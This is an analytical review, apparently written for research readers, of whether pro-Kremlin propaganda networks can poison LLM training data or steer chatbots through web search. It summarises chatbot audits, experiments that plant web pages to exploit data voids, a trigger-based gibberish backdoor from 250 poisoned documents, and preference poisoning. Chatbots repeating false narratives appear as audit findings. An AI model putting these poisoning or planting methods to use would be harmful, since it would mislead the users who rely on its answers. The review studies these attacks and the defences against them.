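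Searching a finished corpus directly would be better than estimating. Zhang and colleagues did this for the computer-generated nonsense that a program called Nepenthes produces to trap crawlers. Two monthly crawls from 2025 contained 36 pages from one Nepenthes site. The team searched the corresponding part of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36. Nonsense is easier to filter out than news, so a larger share of Pravda articles would probably get through.

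Searching by domain name can also count legitimate journalism as propaganda. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network and found nearly two million documents for 2024 alone. But his results begin in 2013, ten years before the first Pravda site opened, and two thirds of them are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known, legitimate newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, which the search probably caught. Brandizzi classed only 2.68 per cent of the documents as hardcore propaganda. He also found 21,998 matches in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered NVIDIA dataset, where they were fifteen times as common as in the low-quality part. A working quality filter would produce this result if most of the matches are real journalism, though Brandizzi worried that propaganda was passing as good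 text.

### Comments on other people's pages

A propagandist can also post comments on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often such comments would reach a training corpus. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chance that a page has comments, the chance that the added comment remains after text extraction, and the chance that the page then passes the filters.

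To find the first number, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of December 2025 and detected comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They did not post anything on real websites. They replaced the existing comments in saved copies of the pages with questions and answers of their own, averaging about 38 words, and ran the copies through the extraction program and filters used for Olmo 3. Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8 per cent passed the general rules, 40.4 per cent of those passed the language filter, and 47.1 per cent of those passed the quality filter, which comes to 5.5 per cent for the three together. The whole estimate is

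P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent.) To have 250 documents in the corpus, an attacker would need 250/0.0013 attempts, or roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that number was enough to create a backdoor in earlier experiments, so it isn't a threshold for changing a model's view of a disputed event. Their own training runs with small models address the effect on preferences separately.

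The 190,000 attempts are spread over randomly chosen pages, nearly all of which have no comments, so far fewer comments would be posted. But the 3.4 per cent includes every page on which the team detected comments, and in the paper's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages, and assuming the other two factors stay the same, the chance of inclusion falls to 0.03 per cent and the number of attempts rises to about 820,000. These figures still don't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page, or for moderators who delete comments before the crawler returns.

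Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 data (0.067 per cent), but this comparison overstates the threat. An attacker would have to try to add text to every page in Common Crawl to reach that many documents, and each would contain a few dozen added words on a page about something else.

The estimate shouldn't be applied to the Pravda network, because all the pages in the sample came from Common Crawl and had already passed the stage at which nearly all the Pravda articles were lost. The page around a comment also helps it get through the filters, which accept or reject whole documents. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much higher than the 5.5 per cent for pages with the added text.

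Advertisements can also put text on many websites at once, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl's saved pages. In 92.9 per cent of cases, the page contained only an empty placeholder, because the advertising network holds an auction and sends the winning advertisement after the page has begun to load in a browser.

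A more elaborate crawler can run the page's programs and wait for the advertisements to appear. In a test on 10,000 pages, most of the slots filled up, but 75.9 per cent of the advertisements sat in a separate frame. Browsers prevent a page from reading a frame that comes from another company's server, so the advertisement's words never became part of the page's text. Another 5.6 per cent of slots contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. About two thirds was topic suggestions that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code.

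### Private crawls and filters

Both studies use Common Crawl to represent what AI companies collect, which used to be a safe assumption. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64 per cent of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its archive, and more than 80 per cent of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from it. But AI companies now also run their own crawlers, and Zhang and colleagues note that the companies don't publish what they fetch or what they keep.

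A private crawl could contain more or less propaganda than Common Crawl. A company that loads pages in a full browser would collect the Glassbridge articles that Common Crawl saved as empty pages, and one with a larger budget might collect far more than 3 per cent of the Pravda network's English site. But either company could also use a blocklist to remove every Pravda domain. DFRLab expects smaller developers to be the most exposed, since they depend more on public archives and often filter them less carefully.

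Anyone can download Llama 3, but its training data is not public, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues wrote in *The FineWeb Datasets* that very little is known about how Meta created it. Partly for this reason, they built FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. Researchers can search a public corpus for a particular source, as Waight and colleagues did when they searched CulturaX for Chinese state-coordinated news. For the models that most people use, researchers can only prompt the finished models and try to infer what they were trained on.

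## Do chatbots repeat these narratives, and is training the cause?

Chatbots sometimes repeat pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Four audits between March 2025 and October 2026 found rates ranging from 5 to 71 per cent of answers, though the highest figure includes answers that cast doubt on the claim. The rates differ mainly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as repetition. There is good evidence that chatbots pick up false stories by searching the web, but none of the audits shows that training also contributes.

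### Four audits

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had carried. It used three prompts for each story: an "innocent" one with a neutral question about the claim, a "leading" one that requested details as if the claim were true, and a "malign" one meant to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6 per cent repeated the false story, 48.2 per cent debunked it and 18.2 per cent did neither. An answer counted as repetition if it presented the story as fact or with only a word of caution. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, although Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine. Fifty-six answers linked to false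 stories on Pravda sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published that October. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 neutral yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through the ordinary web interfaces, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were about widely debunked claims (for example, "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?"), and five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site, but only four of these used the link to support a falsehood.

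The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means getting web pages into chatbots' answers.) The foundation poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, including the claim that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. They wrote prompts in English, French and German for five models: Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and one from Anthropic.

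Of about 3,000 answers, 16.6 per cent helped the operation by endorsing its claims or repeating them uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a Global Disinformation Index (GDI) study that deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, and analysed 128 answers from each about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral in 71 per cent. These figures include answers that named the source and cast doubt on the claim.

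One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, as its defence ministry had announced. GDI says Russia had not captured it. Claude relayed the announcement but added that it could find only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from saying there was no evidence of a capture to stating flatly that Russia had taken the village.

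### Why the rates differ so much

NewsGuard's figure depends heavily on the malign prompts. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025), an article for the German broadcaster DW, reported unpublished figures from the audit showing that chatbots gave wrong answers to neutral or leading prompts "in around 16% of all cases". If this means 16 per cent of the 300 answers to such prompts, the malign prompts produced about two thirds of all the repetitions. If it means 16 per cent of all 450 answers, the rate for neutral and leading prompts was 24 per cent, and the malign prompts still produced about half. A malign prompt is a reasonable test of whether a propagandist could use a chatbot as a writing tool, but it provides little evidence of what chatbots tell ordinary users.

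The other audits also contain narrower figures than the ones most often quoted. For GDI, the narrower figure below is the share of all 128 answers that presented the claim as true. Such answers made up 28 per cent of Claude's repetitions and 48 per cent of Mistral's.

| Audit | Wider count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 33.6% repeated the story, all prompts | 16% or 24%, neutral and leading prompts only |
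| Alyukov and colleagues | 8% linked to a Pravda site | 5% confirmed the false claim |
| Miller and colleagues | 47.5% helped the operation or omitted the source's status | 16.6% helped the operation |
| GDI, Claude | 70% repeated the claim | 20% presented it as true |
| GDI, Mistral | 71% repeated the claim | 34% presented it as true |

On the narrower counts, the range shrinks to between 5 and 34 per cent, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. GDI asked only about subjects that reputable media had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues included three questions on subjects with plenty of good coverage, and none of their questions assumed a falsehood. They changed NewsGuard's "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which a chatbot can answer correctly with "no".

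Timing may have mattered too. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard reported in its audit that several of these stories were false. A chatbot searching in late April could find the audit and press coverage of it. Walter and Muros note that chatbots are more likely to fail on a new falsehood, before fact-checks appear.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for failing to separate claims the chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that classified a story as misinformation counted as a debunk, while one that repeated the story with only a caution counted against the chatbot.

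Answers that repeat a false claim but include a caution are hard to score. In one test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Its answer attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Most readers would be misled, so it seems right to count this as a failure. Claude's answer about Volnoye also repeated a false claim, but it clearly explained where the claim came from and why to doubt it.

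A report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 per cent of chatbot responses, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That figure appears to measure how often chatbots cited state-aligned media, so it's not comparable with a rate of false answers.

The Meta AI example comes from *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. They asked six chatbots with internet access about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, using one neutral and one leading question for each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. In NPR's comparison with ordinary search engines, chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results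 did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine may therefore reduce the risk of being misled, even though chatbots still make mistakes.

### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues tested two explanations for why chatbots link to Pravda sites. One is grooming, in which Russian actors spread falsehoods to get them into training data. The other is data voids, in which a chatbot cites poor sources because it can find nothing better. The researchers reasoned that if grooming worked, the links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But 20 of the 34 links were in answers to the questions about obscure details, 14 were in answers to NewsGuard's questions, and none were in answers to the three general questions. They concluded that data voids were the likely cause.

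The result is good evidence that the Pravda network has not displaced reliable sources on well-covered subjects. But it doesn't rule out an effect on training, because a model can repeat what it learned in training without linking to a source. Training on propaganda should also have its largest effect on obscure subjects, where a few hundred propaganda articles can outnumber everything else written about them. Both explanations therefore predict that chatbots will repeat propaganda mostly on obscure subjects.

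The links also explain few of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. It might have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or guessed. Guessing is plausible because Gemini's repeated answers to the same question disagreed 17 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the other chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues thought the chatbots were unlikely to have made up their answers, partly because several failed on the same questions. But two chatbots can easily make the same wrong guess on a yes-or-no question.

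A deliberate campaign can also exploit a data void. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 claims, such as a story that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published a single web page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Of the answers that used or cited a planted page's content, 73 per cent gave no warning about it. The claims were too new to be in any model's training data, so the chatbots must have found them by searching.

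The pages' success depended mostly on where they were published. Pages on an established website appeared in 56 per cent of answers, compared with 29 per cent for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google and zero for pages on new sites left for search engines to discover. Pages did best when their claims were attached to a recent news event and worst when the question presupposed a conspiracy. Flooding the web is therefore unnecessary when nobody else has written about a subject, but size may still help a network if it attracts links that raise its pages in search results.

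The main reason to doubt that the Pravda sites deliberately exploit data voids is that they copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. Alyukov and colleagues would expect an operation aimed at voids to concentrate on niche subjects. But a network that republishes everything will fill many voids even if its operators don't target them. Any invented story begins in a data void, because reputable outlets have no reason to report something that didn't happen. GDI's questions about places like Volnoye used this kind of void.

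Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "LLM grooming". The American Sunlight Project's definition covers search as well as training, so it includes filling a data void to influence chatbots. Under the narrower definition, which requires an effect on training, none of these audits provides good evidence of grooming.

Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, argues that the Foundation to Battle Injustice built its pages for machines, partly because 98 per cent of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog review of the Demos report, replies that a standard WordPress plug-in adds this setting automatically, and that Demos's own page announcing the report has it too. If so, the setting is almost no evidence of intent. Miller's better argument is that the models cited the operation's material through 437 different links,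 across sites that supported one another. This shows that one source can look like many independent ones, and a model may give a claim more weight when several pages repeat it.

### Defending search

GDI proposes that chatbots' search tools skip any site on an exclusion list, a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states. It tested this on Claude with 191 sites. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of the 34), and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

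One likely reason is that the same claims are available elsewhere. NewsGuard argued in its 2025 audit that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that blocking all of them would still leave the Russian state media and Telegram channels it copies. NewsGuard has a commercial interest, since it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations alongside the audit, but the argument is sound. Excluding such sites can also remove useful information. Claude was able to read Russian state media, so it could say that only they had reported the capture of Volnoye. Labelling the sites to show who runs them might preserve this benefit.

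Alyukov and colleagues prefer to address the voids themselves. They suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a question has few reliable results, and work with news organisations to publish accurate material before propaganda fills the gap. Such material could also help with training. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data.

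Users can do less to protect themselves. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, sceptical prompts did not reliably keep the planted page out of the answer, but they did make warnings more common. Among answers that used or cited the page's content, 41 per cent included a warning when the prompt was sceptical, compared with 16 per cent when it was neutral. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, which he says usually produces a better answer.

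The companies' replies mostly concern whether the tests represent real use. Google told NPR that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. Google had already updated some of the answers. Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft. These fixes only help with stories that have already been identified.

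In response to Demos, OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini, and that the model had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. According to InternetUA, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT cites its sources transparently and filters harmful content. Mistral said that the test used a raw model rather than Vibe Work, its finished product. These are fair reasons not to apply the rates to the companies' current consumer products, though other firms build their own products on raw models. A source familiar with Anthropic said that a team there works to disrupt foreign influence operations and that Claude is designed to present a wide range of perspectives. Presenting a range of perspectives could backfire when one of them is fabricated. Google and xAI did not reply before publication.

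### How to isolate the effect of training

Citations don't show whether a chatbot with search took a false claim from its weights or from a web page. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without links may still rest on a web page. A model without search can still cite a web address, either by inventing it or by recalling it from training. The flyingpenguin review criticises Demos for never checking whether the models had memorised the claims. Miller attributes the results to search and distinguishes this from an attack on training data, but the published rates don't separate the two causes.

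A story's date can sometimes show that a chatbot didn't learn it in training. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye on 19 July 2026, and the models answered GDI's question about it in August, almost certainly too soon for the story to have been in their training data. An older story could have come from training or from a web search.

Researchers can measure the effect of search by keeping the model fixed and changing the documents it reads. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, giving them no documents, Wikipedia articles or state media articles. Reading Wikipedia made the English answers agree more often with the reference answers in seven of eight comparisons, though the reference answers came from Wikipedia, which favours it in this test. Reading state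 media reduced agreement in eight of sixteen comparisons and increased it in two. The models' weights stayed the same, so only the documents could have caused these differences.

When a model answering in one language was given only media from the country associated with that language, its answers shifted towards that country's claims. Giving it media from all the claimants made its answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. The newest models tested were from 2024, so current ones may handle conflicting sources better.

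Researchers can test a model's weights alone by turning search off, which is easy with models that anyone can download. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four such models that developers had adapted from the same base model for different language communities. They asked in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, including denial of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. The composition of the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompt affected the answers more than which community a model was made for. Because the models share a base, any differences in their answers to the same prompt must come from their later training.

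Even when a chatbot gives a false answer without searching the web, the answer alone doesn't show which text was responsible. The model might have learned the story from RT, a Pravda copy or a Western newspaper's account of the propaganda, or it might be agreeing with a leading question. DFRLab's text-completion test can show that a model was trained on a particular article, but not that the article changed what the model believes.

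Researchers can isolate the effect of a text by comparing copies of a model that trained on it with copies that didn't. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, training the comparison copies on matched truthful documents. Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude without the propaganda, so the direct evidence about training comes from models that researchers can train themselves.

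## How much repetition does it take to change a factual belief?

The amount of repetition needed depends mostly on what else the model's training data contains about the same subject. A few hundred short comments can start to shift a small base model's preference between two products that hardly anyone else has compared. But when researchers retrained models on text about well-known facts, few answers changed until about half of the new text was false.

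### The 250-document result

The best-known number comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

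A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The poisoned share therefore fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on examples), where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

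*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution does matter when the number of poisoned examples is close to the minimum. In one fine-tuning experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. With 1,500 poisoned examples, it persisted among 400,000 clean ones. Over a wide range, the model needed some clean data to learn the behaviour. This is probably because a backdoor requires the model to respond differently with and without the trigger, and clean examples show it how to respond without the trigger.

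Accurate text in the training data contradicts a false claim, but nothing there contradicts an invented trigger. A model does best by matching the frequencies in its data. If the trigger appears *k* times and gibberish always follows, the ideal probability of gibberish after the trigger is *k*/*k*, or 1, however large the rest of the corpus is. The attacker only has to make *k* large enough for the model to learn the pattern.

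Suppose that *k* documents give a false account of an event and *n* documents give the true one. The ideal probability of the false account is *k*/(*k* + *n*). With 250 false documents, this is 83 per cent if there are 50 true ones and 2.4 per cent if there are 10,000. A larger crawl will usually find more true accounts of a well-known event, so a propagandist would need more false ones to reach the same probability.

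Souly and colleagues don't apply their threshold of 250 to propaganda. They say they tested a narrow selection of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Graf and colleagues, like DFRLab, do cite the threshold when discussing propaganda, and conclude that comments on web pages could enter training data at rates that "exceed known poisoning thresholds". They consider both attackers who want to break a model and attackers who want it to repeat a narrative, but the threshold is relevant only to the first kind.

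### Measuring the strength of a belief

To study disputed claims, researchers need to see a belief weaken before the model's answer changes. A common measure is

B = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

where both probabilities are for the same question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Marseille" 0.15, with the rest spread over other continuations. Then B = ln(0.60/0.15) = ln 4, or about 1.39. After training on false pages, it gives "Paris" 0.20 and "Marseille" 0.40, so B is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The model has gone from favouring Paris by four to one to favouring Marseille by two to one.

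A positive B means that the model gives the truth a higher probability than the falsehood, and a larger B means higher odds in favour of the truth. If B fell from 4.6 to 0.7, those odds would drop from 100:1 to 2:1. The model would still usually get the question right, so a test that only counted correct answers might miss most of the change.

One weakness of the measure is that short answers tend to score higher whether or not they are true, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Krestnikov's models seemed to prefer a consistent false rule slightly over the truth, but the false solutions were on average about half a token shorter, and much of the preference disappeared when he compared only solutions of equal length.

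B also compares the truth with just one falsehood, so it overstates how strongly a model favours the truth when a lie has several versions. In Krestnikov's smallest models, the correct solution won 47 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons when the training text contained one false rule and 79 per cent when it contained two, yet its share of the total probability stayed at 48 per cent. B could therefore understate the success of a campaign that spreads many versions of its story.

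### Retraining models on well-known facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, used B to track models as they learned false versions of settled facts. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on passages about 52 facts, such as the capital of France or the fastest animal. Each fact appeared in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Either 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the passages were false.

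The table shows how often the models wrote the false answer, and the average log odds for the answer's first token in the final layer of what appears to be the 3-billion-weight model. Positive log odds favour the truth. The last column gives the calculated log odds for a model that exactly copied the split in the new text.

| False share of new text | False answers, all sizes | Measured log odds | Log odds from copying the split |
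|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 | no lower limit |

As the poisoning increased, false answers mostly replaced true ones, while the share of answers that matched neither version stayed between about 25 and 35 per cent. The paper's abstract says that false shares of 50 to 100 per cent flipped more than 55 per cent of responses, but the detailed results show this only at false shares of 90 and 100 per cent.

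At 50 per cent the two measures seem to conflict. Fewer than a third of the written answers were false, yet log odds of −1.5 favour the false answer by about 4.5 to one. This may be because the facts varied a great deal, and a few very large changes in belief can make the average log odds negative. At 10 per cent, few of the answers changed. The models had already learned the true answers in their original training, and nine tenths of the new text confirmed them.

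Churina and colleagues found that a model's preferences often stayed stable over many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and then shifted quickly towards the false answers. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with about 100,000 tokens, but its settings allow up to 1,024 tokens a step, or about a million in total. By then, at four passages a step, the model had trained on roughly 77 passages about each fact.

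The changes may seem sudden partly because the team classed each belief as true or false by the sign of B. A belief whose B fell steadily from +3 to −3 would therefore appear to flip at one checkpoint. This wouldn't explain why many beliefs changed at about the same time, but their similar training might.

The models did more than recite the training text. One that had learned that hockey players hit a ball, not a puck, gave the false answer to both a direct question and a true-or-false question. Early in training, models could also fluently justify false answers, such as that helium has four protons. When questioned in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but more of their mistakes matched neither the true version nor the false one. A false belief learned in one language may therefore carry over only partly to others.

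The most important limitation is that all the training text was about the disputed facts. When half of the text on the subject was false, so was half of all the text used in this stage of training, so the experiment can't show which share mattered. Real web crawls contain billions of pages on other subjects. The narrow training text also sharply lowered the models' scores on a test of common sense, and after 1,000 steps it often made their justifications break down into repetition. Control models trained on unpoisoned text declined much less on the same test.

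Beliefs about concrete, well-known facts changed most, while beliefs about specialised or time-specific facts stayed comparatively stable. This goes against the idea that obscure subjects are easiest to change, but it doesn't tell us much about data voids, because the experiment gave every fact plenty of new text. It does suggest that a model's familiarity with a fact may not prevent its belief from changing once the new text is overwhelmingly false.

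### Poisoning a model from the start

A more realistic test mixes a little false text into ordinary pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) introduced this design for beliefs in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. (A different team ran the Poison Fountain tests.) They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison.

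They used 50 product comparisons, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the lengths of the Yangtze and the Nile. For the factual comparisons, they always promoted the wrong answer. They wrote 50 questions about each comparison, put 40 into the training text as conversations with an assistant, and kept 10 for testing. The attacks used no trigger. An attack succeeded if the model assigned the promoted answer a higher probability than its rival, which for a factual comparison means B was below zero.

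The poisoned models leaned towards the promoted answers on both products and facts, and still did so measurably after post-training. But the poisoning used a lot of text. At 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, it came to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, if the team divided them evenly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test beliefs at any lower rate. Their abstract reports success at 0.001 per cent, but only for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish.

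Graf and colleagues tested lower rates. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text from the Olmo 3 project, with poison making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of tokens. Each model's poison was about one pair of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. The team wrote 60 short texts favouring one company in each pair, trained models on 40 of them and tested on the other 20, which gave different reasons for the same preference.

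Without poison, the 1.3-billion-weight base model preferred the chosen company in 52.5 per cent of comparisons. This rose by 11.2 points at the lowest poison rate, 18.7 at the middle one and 19.0 at the highest. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the differences from a clean model were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. The test used 20 texts for each of three company pairs, so these differences amount to only one or two comparisons out of 60 and are weak evidence that any effect survived.

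Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so a larger model's training data contained more poison at the same poison rate. The next table lists ten of the fifteen results by the amount of poison, calculated from each model's size and poison rate.

| Poison tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | 6.5 |
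| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260M | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The amount of poison predicts the shift better than the poison rate does. For example, the 65-million-weight model at a poison rate of 0.01 per cent and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001 per cent were both trained on roughly 270,000 tokens of poison and shifted by similar amounts.

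At a poison rate of 0.001 per cent, the shift in preference rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This is a problem for the view that only the poison's share of the text on a topic matters. All the models drew on the same kind of web text, so at a given poison rate the poison should have made up about the same share of the text on Citroen and Renault for every model, and the shift should have been about the same too. Larger models may learn more from each example, but the simplest explanation is that a model needs a certain amount of exposure to learn a preference at all.

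Adding more poison beyond about 2.6 million tokens had little effect. If each text was about 50 tokens long, the model had by then been trained on each of the 40 texts about 1,300 times, and it probably had nothing more to learn from repetition. New arguments might have shifted it further. Developers would also remove many exact copies from real training data, although copies posted as comments would be harder to catch because each is on a different page.

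Company preferences are easy to change. The clean models scored between 52 and 55 per cent, so the propaganda had almost no existing preference to overcome, and most web pages that mention Boeing don't argue about whether it is better than Airbus. A model's belief in a well-documented fact would presumably be harder to change, but Graf and colleagues didn't test factual claims.

### When a fact is too rare to learn

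Even with no opposing text, repeating a fact many times doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Research on ordinary facts generally finds that frequency helps. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites work in which models answered a question better when their training data contained more related documents, and worse when researchers removed them. But *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a threshold below which models learned almost nothing.

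In one experiment, researchers invented biographies of 320,000 people and mixed them with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights remembered almost none of the details when the biographies made up a quarter or less of the mix, and its recall began to improve steadily only above about 30 per cent. The researchers then trained a model on a 20 per cent mix for much longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still remembered almost nothing. Those appearances were spread over 512 billion tokens, so each biography came up only about six times per billion tokens.

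Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its prediction errors most by storing patterns that come up often, so it doesn't store facts that come up too rarely. Larger models have more capacity, so their threshold is lower. This may help explain why the larger models in the backdoor experiment needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, even though the documents made up a smaller share of their training text.

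The threshold also depends on how many different facts the text covers. When the team kept the biographies' share of the mix constant but used fewer of them, each one appeared more often and the models memorised many more. A campaign that repeats a few stories should therefore be more effective than one that publishes the same amount of text about thousands of stories. The Pravda network copies almost everything its sources publish, so its total output overstates how often any one claim would appear in a model's training data.

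### What 40,000 pages amount to

DFRLab's count of about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English site shows how misleading a single percentage can be. In a crawl of two billion pages, they make up

40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002

or 0.002 per cent. This is twice the lowest poison rate in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, which shifted their largest base model by 11 points, so it might seem that the network has already published enough to shift a model's beliefs.

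But 0.002 per cent is a share of pages, and the experiment measured shares of tokens. If the average Pravda article has 600 tokens, 40,000 articles contain 24 million tokens. That is 0.0004 per cent of a pretraining run of 5.9 trillion tokens, the length of Olmo 3's, assuming every page passes the filters and the model trains on each one once. The real share could be much lower after filtering, or higher if the developer repeats some of the text.

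More importantly, all the poison in each of Graf and colleagues' models was about one pair of companies, while the Pravda pages cover many subjects. Suppose the 40,000 pages tell 4,000 stories, with ten pages on each. If other publishers have 10,000 pages about one of these stories, Pravda supplies about 0.1 per cent of the pages on it. If another story is about the supposed capture of a village so obscure that only two other pages mention it, Pravda supplies 83 per cent. The network's share of the whole crawl is the same in both cases, but a model is more likely to learn the false story in the second.

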